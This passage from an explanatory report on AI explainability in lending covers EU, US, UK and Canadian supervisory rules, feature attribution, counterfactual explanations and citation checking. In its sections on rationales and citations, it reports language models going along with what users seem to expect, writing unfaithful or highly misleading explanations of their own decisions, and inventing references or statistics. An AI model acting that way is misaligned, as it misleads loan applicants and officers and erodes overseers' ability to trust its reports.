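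Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies when a business bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness and setting prices for life and health insurance, but not most legal research or audit work. Article 86 doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

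A generated memo can't satisfy this article by itself. The agent writes the memo before the loan officer makes a decision, so it can't include whether the officer checked the figures, overruled part of the recommendation or simply clicked "approve". The bank has to supply that part of the explanation from its own records.

The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones the main duties for high-risk uses such as credit assessment to 2 December 2027. The Commission's wording delays the chapter that classifies these systems and sets their duties, but Article 86 is in a different chapter. Arguably, the right has applied since August, or it has to wait because it covers only systems that the delayed chapter classifies as high-risk. A lender would lose little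 by preparing now, since answering requests under the GDPR requires much of the same information.

### What US guidance on models leaves out

Banks and insurers test, document, monitor and challenge their models through procedures they call "model risk management". From 2011, US banks organised theirs around guidance called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

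Under SR 26-2, a bank first judges how much depends on a model, by the size of the business it affects and the purpose it serves, and then tests it accordingly. Validation has three parts:

- The bank examines the model's design and assumptions. If the theory is hard to evaluate, measures of interpretability or a comparison with other models may be more practical.
- It compares the model's outputs with what later happened, such as which borrowers defaulted.
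- It monitors the model in use, because customers and markets change.

People with enough expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed should also criticise it, which the agencies call "effective challenge".

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves each bank to decide, through its own governance, what controls these systems need. The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules. In the loan case, it therefore covers neither the agent nor the 43% rule, which is too simple to count as a model. If the bank also used a statistical model to predict defaults, the guidance would cover only that part of the process.

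SR 26-2 mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not binding, even for the models it covers, and a bank won't face criticism just for ignoring it. The agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or violations of law.

The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* agreed that SR 11-7 was a poor fit for language models, but criticised the agencies for removing it without replacing it. It predicted that examiners would still ask about testing and effective challenge. It also noted that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule, even though the agencies had issued it as guidance. Banks therefore have some reason to doubt that guidance is optional.

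The prediction about examiners seems to have been right. In summer 2026, Quartz journalist Tolomia (2026) described a Reuters report that examiners from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, were asking about AI in every routine examination. Their questions covered its use in lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. The examiners were mostly gathering facts and had not demanded particular practices.

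### The OCC's examiner framework

In November the OCC gave its examiners *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for evaluating how banks use AI, mainly generative AI and agents. A recent executive order introduced the term "Super Intelligence" for AI in general, so the title doesn't refer to a system more intelligent than people. The OCC acknowledges that AI helped to prepare the document.

The framework has sixteen components, grouped under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Its overarching principle is that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. A bank may sort its uses of AI by those consequences, by how much authority the system has and by how closely people oversee it, all of which matter more than technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-following agent that can start payments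 could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists further factors, including whether the bank can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data is and how explainable the system is. The table applies some of these factors to two versions of the loan agent that use the same language model.

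| Factor | Agent drafts a memo for the loan officer | Agent refuses applicants and pays out loans itself |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of an error | A bad recommendation that the officer may catch | A wrongful refusal, or money lent against the bank's policy |
| Authority handed over | The agent recommends | The agent decides and acts |
| Human oversight | The officer approves each decision beforehand | Staff watch the system and can stop it |
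| Reversibility | The officer discards the draft | The bank has to find the applicant or recover the money |
| Explainability | The officer can give their own reasons | The bank has to rely on the trace and on tests |

The agent that pays out loans would belong in a higher tier, although its model is no more complex. The framework's tiers are illustrative, so a bank can set different boundaries between them.

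Testing and documentation belong to the assurance group, which covers evidence that the controls keep working. The rigor, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how much the use matters. Before putting an agent into service, a bank may also document its intended and excluded uses, who can start it, which data and systems it can reach, which actions it can take, and when a person has to review or suspend it. The document might allow the loan agent to read credit reports but not to contact applicants. An examiner could then compare the trace with the permissions, which is easier than judging whether the agent's reasoning was sound.

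The OCC also wants monitoring to cover rare failures that could do serious harm, not just average performance. If an agent misreads 1% of payslips, its average accuracy looks good, but the bank would want to know if nearly all the misread payslips came from one employer whose staff the agent then refuses.

The framework does not change a bank's duties to its customers. Morrison Foerster notes in its summary that existing legal obligations still apply, and that AI's opacity may make outcomes harder to explain. An examiner who finds a bank sending inaccurate refusal notices can therefore act under Regulation B, regardless of the framework's status.

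According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, and nothing in it is an enforceable standard. A bank that knows its examiner has read the framework will probably still prepare for questions based on it.

Many smaller banks also answer to state agencies. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reported in September that the agencies' umbrella group had published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners to use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so this material may reach more banks than the OCC's, although federal agencies supervise most of the largest ones.

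### The United Kingdom and Canada

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has long refused to write rules specifically for AI. It expects firms to apply existing rules, including the Consumer Duty, which requires them to avoid causing foreseeable harm and to give customers the information they need. Firms struggled to tell how these rules applied to new uses of AI, and a parliamentary committee recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of 2026.

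The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision and its testing programmes for firms. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, identifies three main subjects in the FCA's publication: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. It advises firms to compare each of their AI uses with the examples and keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations.

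Lawyers disagree about how much the examples help. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, argued that they do little to clarify what the regulator expects, and that AI exposes a gap in the accountability of senior managers. A firm whose agent resembles neither the good example nor the bad one has to guess. The FCA may still enforce its general rules. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect the regulator to act on failings it has found at more than 200 firms.

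The FCA set out its position on AI agents on 24 November in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). According to Albu's summary, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), a firm and its senior managers remain responsible for an AI agent whether they built it or bought it. They should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy it has, what risks it creates, and what controls it needs in normal running and under stress. The FCA is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investments.

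This requires a firm to understand the system's limits and controls, which it could arguably do without knowing why the model produced each word. A senior manager at the bank would need to know that the loan agent can't approve a loan alone, what happens when it can't read a payslip, and who can switch it off. The manager could not excuse a failure by saying the supplier keeps the model's workings secret.

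Unlike the United States, Canada includes AI and machine learning in its main guidance on models, Guideline E-23, which applies to federally regulated banks and insurers. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. In its 2023 draft, the regulator already expected a bank's validators to confirm that the people who rely on a model can understand it. A bank that operates in both countries may therefore have to put the same loan agent through model risk management in Canada but not in the United States.

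### Should supervisors accept less explainable models?

Strict explainability requirements could stop banks from using models that would make better decisions. Another problem is that existing guidelines call for the most scrutiny of the riskiest models, and a model can be risky partly because it is hard to explain. In September 2025, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues proposed a way to address these problems.

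Under one proposal, supervisors could require models for critical activities that people can understand directly, or at least several methods for explaining a black box. A developer who prefers a complex model would have to show how much it improves on a simpler one under a range of conditions. More controversially, a supervisor could grant a waiver to a model that does not fully meet the explainability standard if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models.

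The waiver would be available only if the model falls slightly short of the standard, and the supervisor would also take into account how risky the use is. It would come with safeguards, which might work as follows for a lender:

- Stability tests, some of them by outsiders. The bank reruns the same past applications every week and checks that the recommendations stay the same.
- Monitoring of outputs, with better data management and human oversight to make up for the missing explanation.
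- Circuit breakers. Software halts the system automatically if, say, the share of refusals doubles in a day.
- An exit plan. For uses that could seriously harm customers or the bank, the bank must be ready to stop using the model quickly when it finds a flaw.

The proposal is more cautious about models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold against losses. Supervisors could allow complex models only for certain kinds of loan, or set a higher output floor, which limits how far a bank's own model can reduce the requirement. Suppose a bank's risk-weighted loans come to 100 million under the standard method and 60 million under its own model. Under the 72.5% floor in the international Basel III rules, the bank must use at least 72.5 million. An 85% floor would raise that to 85 million, so an error in an opaque model could do less damage.

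The trade-off between accuracy and explainability may be rarer than the proposal assumes. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a report co-published by the Canadian regulator questions whether complex models always predict better. Rudin's examples support this doubt for tabular data. If a good simple model usually exists, a waiver might reward banks that did not look hard enough for one. Requiring banks to compare the complex model with simpler ones addresses this, provided they build the simpler ones with equal care.

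It may also be hard to prove that a model is clearly better. Suppose an agent that chooses its own steps makes 6 mistakes on 200 past applications and a fixed workflow makes 10. Even if the agent was right on every file the workflow got right, and on four more, this is weak evidence that the agent is more accurate. If two equally accurate systems disagreed on four files, one of them would be right on all four about one time in eight. For memos and summaries, the bank may have no agreed correct answers to count mistakes against.

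Safeguards such as stability tests and circuit breakers don't replace everything an explanation provides. A model that consistently refuses people because of their neighbourhood would pass a stability test and wouldn't trip a circuit breaker. Human oversight, if it works at all, is also harder when the reviewer has no reliable reasons to examine.

Some supervisors are stricter. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates treats a third-party model that a firm does not fully understand as unfit for purpose. International guidance for insurance supervisors, also from 2025, suggests that insurers consider simpler models where the risks are high or the explanation tools have limitations. It suggests they could also restrict complex AI to checking and refining traditional models. However, the same guidance accepts added controls and human oversight for highly complex systems that can't reach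 the desired level of explainability, which brings it closer to the proposal.

Supporters of the waiver could point out that methods for explaining black-box models can misrepresent them, and can give very different explanations after a small change in the data. A bank that relies on these methods may meet the standard on paper but understand little about its model. Honest evidence of good performance, with a tested way to stop the system, could protect customers better than an unreliable explanation. This argument is fairly strong for fraud detection, where a bank quickly learns which alerts were right. It is weaker for lending, because the bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

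The waiver would probably not cover a free loan agent. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want it only for models with a limited explainability gap, and they expect that language models may be limited to low-risk work because banks don't know how they were trained. A supervisor also can't waive an applicant's right to an explanation. Even if a bank proved that its agent made far fewer mistakes than its loan officers, US law would still require the bank to give each applicant it refused the specific reasons.

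## What kind of explanation can a non-specialist act on?

A rejected applicant can usually do most with a counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest change to the facts that would have changed the decision. Scores for the importance of each factor are more useful to engineers. A language model's explanations of its own output are easy to read, but a bank should test them before anyone relies on them.

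An explanation is decision-relevant if it helps its reader accept, contest or change a decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, similarly aim to help people affected by automated decisions understand the decision, have grounds to contest it, and learn what they could change to get a different result. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. For example, if a lender refuses a loan because of the applicant's neighbourhood but cites debts in the refusal letter, paying off a car loan early will not change the result. A faithful explanation can also be useless if it is too technical for its reader.

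### Scores for each factor

Feature attribution scores how much each fact in a single case, called a feature, raised or lowered a model's output. It requires a model that someone can run many times.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted them to explain models, in a method called SHAP. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank's scoring model gives these chances of refusal when it knows some of the applicant's facts and uses typical values for the rest:

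| Facts taken from the applicant's file | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Income only | 20% |
| Debt payments only | 50% |
| Both | 90% |

The debt payments add 40 percentage points if they come first and 70 if they come after the income, so their Shapley value is the average, 55. The income adds 10 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes after the debt payments, so its Shapley value is 25. The two values add up to the full 80-point difference between this applicant and a typical one.

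With a set *F* of features, the score of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

*v*(*S*) is the model's output when it knows only the facts in *S*, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those facts come before *i*. Lundberg and Lee showed that only this way of adding up scores meets three reasonable conditions: the scores sum to the output, a missing fact gets zero, and a fact's score never falls when the model changes so that the fact contributes more.

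LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, imitates the model in the neighbourhood of one case:

1. Make many altered copies of the case.
2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
4. Fit a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a few features, that reproduces the model's answers on those copies.

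The weights in the formula are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

$$L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where *L* measures how badly *g* imitates the real model *f* near the case *x*, π<sub>x</sub> sets how much nearby copies count, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. If the real model behaves erratically even near the case, no simple formula will fit, and the explanation will be wrong. LIME can at least report how good the fit is.

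Such scores are good for finding faults. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that sorted online posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism, with 94% accuracy. Using LIME, they found that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. An engineer can fix this by cleaning the data.

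A customer can do much less with scores. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reproduce an example for insurers in which a policyholder learns that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. The policyholder still doesn't know how much a smaller car would save.

Reading the scores as advice can even be harmful. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) calculated Shapley values for a conventional model that predicted loan repayment from 21 facts. They report that higher interest rates raised its predicted chance of repayment. This may be because the data also included the lender's risk grade, which is closely tied to the rate. The score describes how the model uses the rate given the other facts, so a borrower should not conclude that asking for a higher rate would help.

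### Why scores suit tables better than text

In a table, "monthly debt payments" has a meaning on its own, and the bank can replace an applicant's figure with a typical one and still have a sensible application. But the usual shortcut of treating features as independent can produce impossible applicants, such as someone with a large loan and tiny instalments.

Words in a text depend on each other for meaning, so a score for the word "not" in "has not missed a payment" means little by itself. A language model may also fill gaps by guessing. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite research in which models still classified texts as positive or negative after every word that expressed a feeling had been removed.

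The number of feature combinations is another obstacle. Twenty-one features have about 2.1 million combinations, and *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) calls the exact calculation intractable for inputs of thousands of tokens. Researchers therefore sample the combinations. To score three small language models, AlMarri and colleagues needed about 440 model calls per loan, or about 110,000 per model for 250 loans.

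Their results give reason for caution about models' explanations of their own predictions. Gemma 2 9B's output stated that a higher debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely, but its Shapley values suggested that high ratios pushed its prediction towards repayment. These values are rough because they rest on only four random orders of the features per loan. The models also date from 2024. Still, the disagreement is about the debt-to-income ratio, which decides the loan case.

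*Shapley in Context* (2026), which supports using Shapley values on financial text, suggests combining features into groups to reduce computation. If a bank treats each of six documents in a loan file as one feature, it has only 64 combinations to run. But the result may be no more specific than "the credit report mattered most".

Random variation in the model's outputs can also distort the scores. The Shapley calculation uses each combination of inputs more than once, and if the model answers differently each time, the scores may no longer sum to the output. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) restores the sum by storing the answer for each combination and reusing it. The stored answer could still be unusual, so storing an average of several runs is better.

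### The nearest case with a different decision

A counterfactual explanation needs the case, the decision system and a measure of distance between cases. For a case *x* and a decision *f*(*x*), it is the nearest changed case *x*′ that gets a different decision:

$$x' = \arg\min_{x'} d(x, x') \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x') \neq f(x)$$

In the loan case, cutting monthly debt payments by 150, to 2,150, brings the ratio down to the limit. So does raising income by about 349, to about 5,349 (2,300 / 0.43).

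Which of these is nearer depends on the measure of distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that fact usually varies from person to person:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

MAD stands for median absolute deviation. Suppose half of all applicants have incomes within 1,200 of the median income, and half have debt payments within 400 of the median payment. The distance is then 349 / 1,200, or about 0.29, for the change in income and 150 / 400, or about 0.38, for the change in payments. By this measure the rise in income is the smaller change, although it is more than twice as large in money. But an applicant with two instalments left on a car loan would find the change in payments easier, because some of those payments are about to end.

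It is therefore better to give the applicant both options, and Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) provide a mathematical reason to do so in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*. They proved that in general no method that gives a single explanation can both point to a change that works and stay stable when the case changes slightly. For example, two almost identical applicants could get different advice because the income route is slightly shorter for one and the debt route for the other. The proof covers SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals, and one way to avoid the problem is to provide a set of explanations.

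A counterfactual can also help an applicant contest a decision if it includes the figures the bank used. If the bank writes that it counted payments of 2,300 and would have accepted 2,150, an applicant who actually pays 2,030 will notice the mistake.

One weakness of counterfactuals is that the simple method holds all other facts constant. Someone who raises their income by changing jobs, for example, also shortens their time with their current employer, which a lender may count against them. The method can also suggest impossible changes. Wachter and colleagues tested it on a small neural network that predicted law students' grades from data known to produce racial bias. For Black students, the counterfactuals included being white. Students could not act on this, but it was good evidence that the predictions depended on race.

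A counterfactual explanation describes only some of the facts that affect a decision, so a fact it leaves out may still have mattered. For example, "You would have been approved with payments of 2,150" can be true even if the applicant's neighbourhood also affected the decision.

### Testing the claim

If ordinary software applies the 43% rule, the bank can find the counterfactual with arithmetic. If an agent weighs the whole file, the bank has to find out how the agent would respond if the file were different. Asking the model what would have changed its decision is a tempting shortcut.

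*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested this shortcut on seven models. Each model used two to four facts per case to predict whether a person earned over $50,000, a house cost over $1.5 million or a patient had heart disease. The researchers first ran each model on every possible combination of facts, so they knew exactly where its decisions changed. They then asked it for counterfactuals and tested these in a new session.

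When asked simply for a counterfactual, the models nearly always gave one that changed their decision, but the change was usually far larger than needed. The counterfactuals from OpenAI's o3 always changed its decision but overshot by between 16% and 50% of the full range, depending on the task. To turn a cheap house into an expensive one, it used the largest values available 46% of the time, including 10,000 square feet of floor space. An equivalent answer in the loan case would be "You would have been approved if you had no debts and earned 20,000 a month", which is true but doesn't help the applicant.

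When asked for the smallest change that would alter a decision, the models usually made one that was too small. On the income task, this reduced the share of counterfactuals that worked from 97% to 36% on average. A loan applicant might be advised to cut payments by 20, do it, and be refused again at a ratio of 45.6%. For one model, the researchers reworded the income task in 50 ways, and 91% of the failed counterfactuals failed under every wording, so random variation doesn't explain these failures.

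These models are now more than a year old, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear sign that more capable models did better. By contrast, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found that across ten open models, each doubling in size went with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of counterfactuals that worked. But their tasks used text such as film reviews, where replacing "terrible" with "great" may be enough to change the result. A loan decision that depends on a numerical limit is closer to the tasks on which models did poorly.

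The bank should therefore treat a model's counterfactual as a suggestion and check it with the changed-case test:

1. Change the debt payments to 2,150 throughout the file.
2. Start a new session, so that the model can't see its earlier recommendation.
3. Run the agent 20 times on the changed file and 20 times on the original.
4. Repeat the test with payments of 2,200. At a ratio of 44% the agent should still recommend refusal. If it doesn't, 150 is not the smallest change that works.

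If the agent recommends approval in all 20 runs at 2,150, the bank can be 95% confident that the agent would do so at least 86% of the time. Its recommendation may well vary at that figure, since Mayne and colleagues found that the model they examined was consistent except in a narrow band around the point where its decision changed. Another 20 runs at 2,100 would show whether a slightly larger cut is safer advice. The bank should also run a copy with the same facts but different formatting, because changes in spacing or punctuation can change a language model's answer.

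### Reasons in the model's own words

The easiest explanation to get from a language model is a written rationale. If the loan officer asks "Why did you decline this?" after the agent has finished, the model reads the file and its own recommendation and writes reasons that would fit. It has no record of the calculation that produced the recommendation. Models also tend to go along with what users seem to expect, and this question suggests that the officer expects a defence of the refusal.

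Having the agent give its reasons before its decision helps only partly, because the decision may already be set by then. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that on some reasoning tasks, researchers could predict a model's final answer from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. Asking for an explanation can also change the accuracy of the decisions, so a bank should test its agent with the same instructions it will use for real applicants.

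Longer instructions may make a rationale more convincing without making it more faithful. When Kalyvas and colleagues asked models to identify the reasons for a decision before writing a counterfactual, the edits more closely matched what people had marked as evidence, but they changed the models' decisions less often.

Some evidence also supports written rationales. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 changed cases in health, business and ethics. Observers who had a model's explanation of one case were 11–37% better, on the researchers' scale, at predicting its behaviour on related cases. The models' own explanations helped more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones, so models seem to have some self-knowledge. However, 5–15% of the explanations were highly misleading. If the same rate applied to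 a lender that refuses 4,000 people a year, 200–600 of them would get a highly misleading letter.

A rationale is therefore a reasonable source of ideas about what drove a decision. Wang similarly accepts that fluent rationales can suggest hypotheses or communicate a possible reason, but does not accept that they identify the real one.

### Training the explanation and the decision together

Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026), in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, tried to build better explanations into the model itself. Their method, LEXMA, has the model write its reasoning, then a short explanation, and then its prediction of whether the lender approved the loan. They used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and US mortgage applications from 2024, of which lenders had approved about 75%. The training had three stages:

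1. GPT-5 wrote an explanation and a decision for 30,000 applications, and the small model learned to imitate them. If GPT-5's decision differed from the lender's, the researchers told it that it was wrong and had it write a new answer as if it were the first.
2. The small model wrote several complete answers for each of 15,000 other applications. An answer scored 1 if its prediction matched the lender's decision and 0 if it didn't. Training made the answers that beat their group's average more likely. If six of eight were right, the average was 0.75, so each right answer counted as +0.25 and each wrong one as −0.75.
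3. On 1,000 applications, the model earned rewards for messages to applicants that an American eighth-grader could read and that contained polite phrases such as "thank you".

The second and third stages each trained a separate adapter, a small set of parameters added to the model. The model uses only the correctness adapter when writing to loan officers, and adds the tone adapter when writing to applicants.

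Cheng and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of predicted approvals that the lender really approved) with recall (the share of the lender's approvals that the model predicted):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The table adds a rule that approves everyone, whose scores follow from the 75% approval rate.

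| System | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting (decision trees) | 0.922 | 88.1% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.917 | 87.5% |
| LEXMA, messages to officers | 0.897 | 84.5% |
| LEXMA, messages to applicants | 0.893 | 82.5% |
| Approving everyone | 0.857 | 75.0% |
| GPT-5, messages to applicants | 0.771 | 67.9% |
| GPT-5, messages to officers | 0.730 | 63.9% |

LEXMA scores close to the tree models and far above GPT-5. But GPT-5 is a weak comparison, because it had no training on these lenders' decisions and scored worse than approving everyone would. All the scores measure agreement with past lenders, who may have been wrong about who would repay.

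The tone training changed the model's decisions, which it should not have done. F1 stayed at 0.893, but precision fell from 0.898 to 0.830 and recall rose from 0.889 to 0.967. At a 75% approval rate, these figures imply that the share of lender-refused applications the model approved rose from about 30% to about 59%. An applicant could get a friendly approval message while the officer's version of the same system recommends refusal. A bank can avoid this by settling the decision first and using the tone component only to change the wording.

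Three loan professionals, each with at least 14 years' experience, compared messages from the trained and untrained models on ten applications each and preferred the trained model in 24 of 30 comparisons. On a five-point scale, their average rating rose from 2.4 to 3.6 for how well a message conveyed the reasons and from 2.2 to 3.9 for how well the decision suited the file. Members of the public preferred the trained model's messages in 418 of 536 comparisons. Their ratings rose from 3.4 to 4.1 for whether they could act on the message and from 3.7 to 4.4 for satisfaction.

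These ratings don't isolate the quality of the explanations, because the two models often made different decisions. When writing to applicants in the test data, the untrained model approved roughly 58% of them and the trained model about 87%. If the rated messages were typical, some of the extra satisfaction may have been a response to good news.

The study also doesn't show that the explanations are faithful. The researchers didn't test whether changing a fact named in an explanation would change the prediction. They argue that because the prediction comes after the explanation, rewarding correct predictions should favour explanations that lead to them. But the model still has the whole file as input when it predicts, and it may have reached an answer before it wrote the explanation.

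The training data is another reason for doubt. There are only two possible decisions, so telling GPT-5 that it was wrong revealed the right one, and its new explanation justified a decision it had already been given. If GPT-5 was about as accurate on the training applications as on the test, this happened in about a third of them. The public data also leaves out detailed credit histories. When a lender refused someone because of missed payments that aren't in the data, the model could only learn to attribute the refusal to something that is in the data.

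A changed-case test would be especially worthwhile here, and a bank could start by changing the share of minority residents in the applicant's neighbourhood. The researchers removed race, ethnicity and sex from the data, but a sample file in the paper still includes that share.

### One decision, three explanations

The first section described what the officer, applicant and auditor each need from an explanation. In *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs*, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2025) also recommend giving experts some indication of uncertainty, and giving auditors counterfactuals and reproducible justifications.

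The safest way to write all three is from one stored record of the figures, the rule and the decision. A language model can turn the record into sentences, but Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that it may leave out or invent causes. They recommend a fixed format and a verification step. Software could check, for example, that every number in the loan letter also appears in the record.

The memo to the officer could read:

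> I recommend declining. Debt payments are 2,300 a month (credit report, page 2) and income is 5,000 (payslips, confirmed by bank statements). The ratio is 46%, above the policy limit of 43%. I found no exception that applies. The credit report is a scan, so please check the 2,300 before you decide.

The letter to the applicant could read:

> We can't offer you this loan because your debt payments are too high for your income. We counted monthly payments of 2,300 and monthly income of 5,000, so your payments are 46% of your income. Our limit is 43%. If either figure is wrong, please tell us and we will look again. You would meet this limit with monthly payments of 2,150 or less at your present income, or with a monthly income of at least 5,349 at your present payments. If you apply again, we would check the rest of your application under the policy in force at that time.

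The note for the auditor, with invented test results, could read:

> The loan officer declined the application on 3 November under clause 4.2 of lending policy 12, after checking both figures against the documents. The archive holds the file, the model version, the instructions and the full trace. We ran the agent 20 times on each version of the file. It recommended refusal in all 20 runs on the original, all 20 with payments of 2,200, and 3 of 20 with payments of 2,150. With payments of 2,100, it recommended approval in every run, whether we kept the original address or used one in another neighbourhood.

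Because of the three refusals at 2,150, the auditor should ask why the agent sometimes rejects applicants exactly at the limit. The applicant's letter is still correct, because the officer applies the policy, which allows 43%.

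## Can citations and confidence scores show which outputs are right?

Citations and confidence scores can help a reader find outputs that are probably wrong, but they can't confirm that the rest are right. The loan memo in the previous section included simple versions of both, with a page number for the debt payments and a warning that the page was a scan. The loan officer can use both without knowing how the model works.

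In recent tests of AI-written research reports, the links nearly always worked, but the linked pages often didn't support the claims. Models also tend to be overconfident, most of all when judging whether a long task has succeeded.

### Where citations come from

Most citations come from retrieval, which the legal research tools in the second section also used. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes the usual set-up, which works like this:

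1. Software divides the documents into chunks, perhaps a paragraph each.
2. A small model turns each chunk into a list of numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. When a question arrives, the software converts it in the same way and fetches the chunks with the closest lists.
4. The language model receives these chunks along with the question and writes an answer, usually with a marker after each sentence for the chunk that supports it.

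The loan agent could find the 43% limit this way in step 6. Retrieval can fail before the model writes anything, for example by fetching the clause on business loans. The model also generates the citation marker as text, so in this basic set-up the marker can point to the wrong chunk. This is one reason the legal tools still made false claims with real citations attached.

### Does the source exist?

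Software can easily check whether a cited web address works. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the addresses that ten AI systems cited in answers to research questions. Between 5% and 18% of the addresses didn't work. The researchers looked these up in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and found no record of 3–13% of all the addresses cited. Most of those probably never existed, although the archive doesn't hold every page.

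Research agents, which search the web in many steps and write long reports, invented 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for models that ran a simple search. A single Google agent, which invented 13.3%, accounts for that gap. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, less than most of the simpler systems did.

These systems date from 2025 or earlier, and the problem is largely fixable. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking web addresses, the share of broken links in the models' final answers fell below 1%. A much smaller model used the same tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged.

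References without links are harder to check. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, graders examined 2,736 references that ChatGPT-5 gave for orthopaedic guidelines. About 7% were invented, and only 49% had every detail right, including the title, year and page numbers.

For the loan memo, a short program can confirm that the file contains a credit report with a second page.

### Does the source support the sentence?

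*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SourceCheckup, a system that checks the citations in AI-generated medical advice. It splits each answer into separate statements, and a language model compares each statement with the sources cited for it. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, this model agreed with a consensus of doctors more often than the doctors agreed with one another.

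Researchers tested seven models on 800 questions. Between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements and nearly half of answers lacked full support. If unsupported statements were spread at random, only about 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported, so the unsupported statements seem to cluster in particular answers. An unsupported statement may still be true, but the reader can't confirm it from the source.

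Two measures are standard here:

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{statements that their citations support}}{\text{statements that need a source}}$$

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their statement}}{\text{all citations}}$$

Suppose a loan memo has ten statements that need a source. The agent adds one citation to each of eight statements, and six of those citations support their statements. Precision is 6/8, or 75%, and recall is 6/10, or 60%. A bank should ask for both, because either one alone is easy to raise. If the agent attached all six documents in the file to every statement, recall could reach 100%, but precision might fall to 17%, and the citations would be useless to the loan officer.

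*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured recall for three leading open-source research agents. Nvidia's AI-Q reached 58.7%, MS-Agent 28.5% and TrajectoryKit 7.1%. TrajectoryKit runs on a small model and often cited real sources for invented statistics. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes, which readers can't open.

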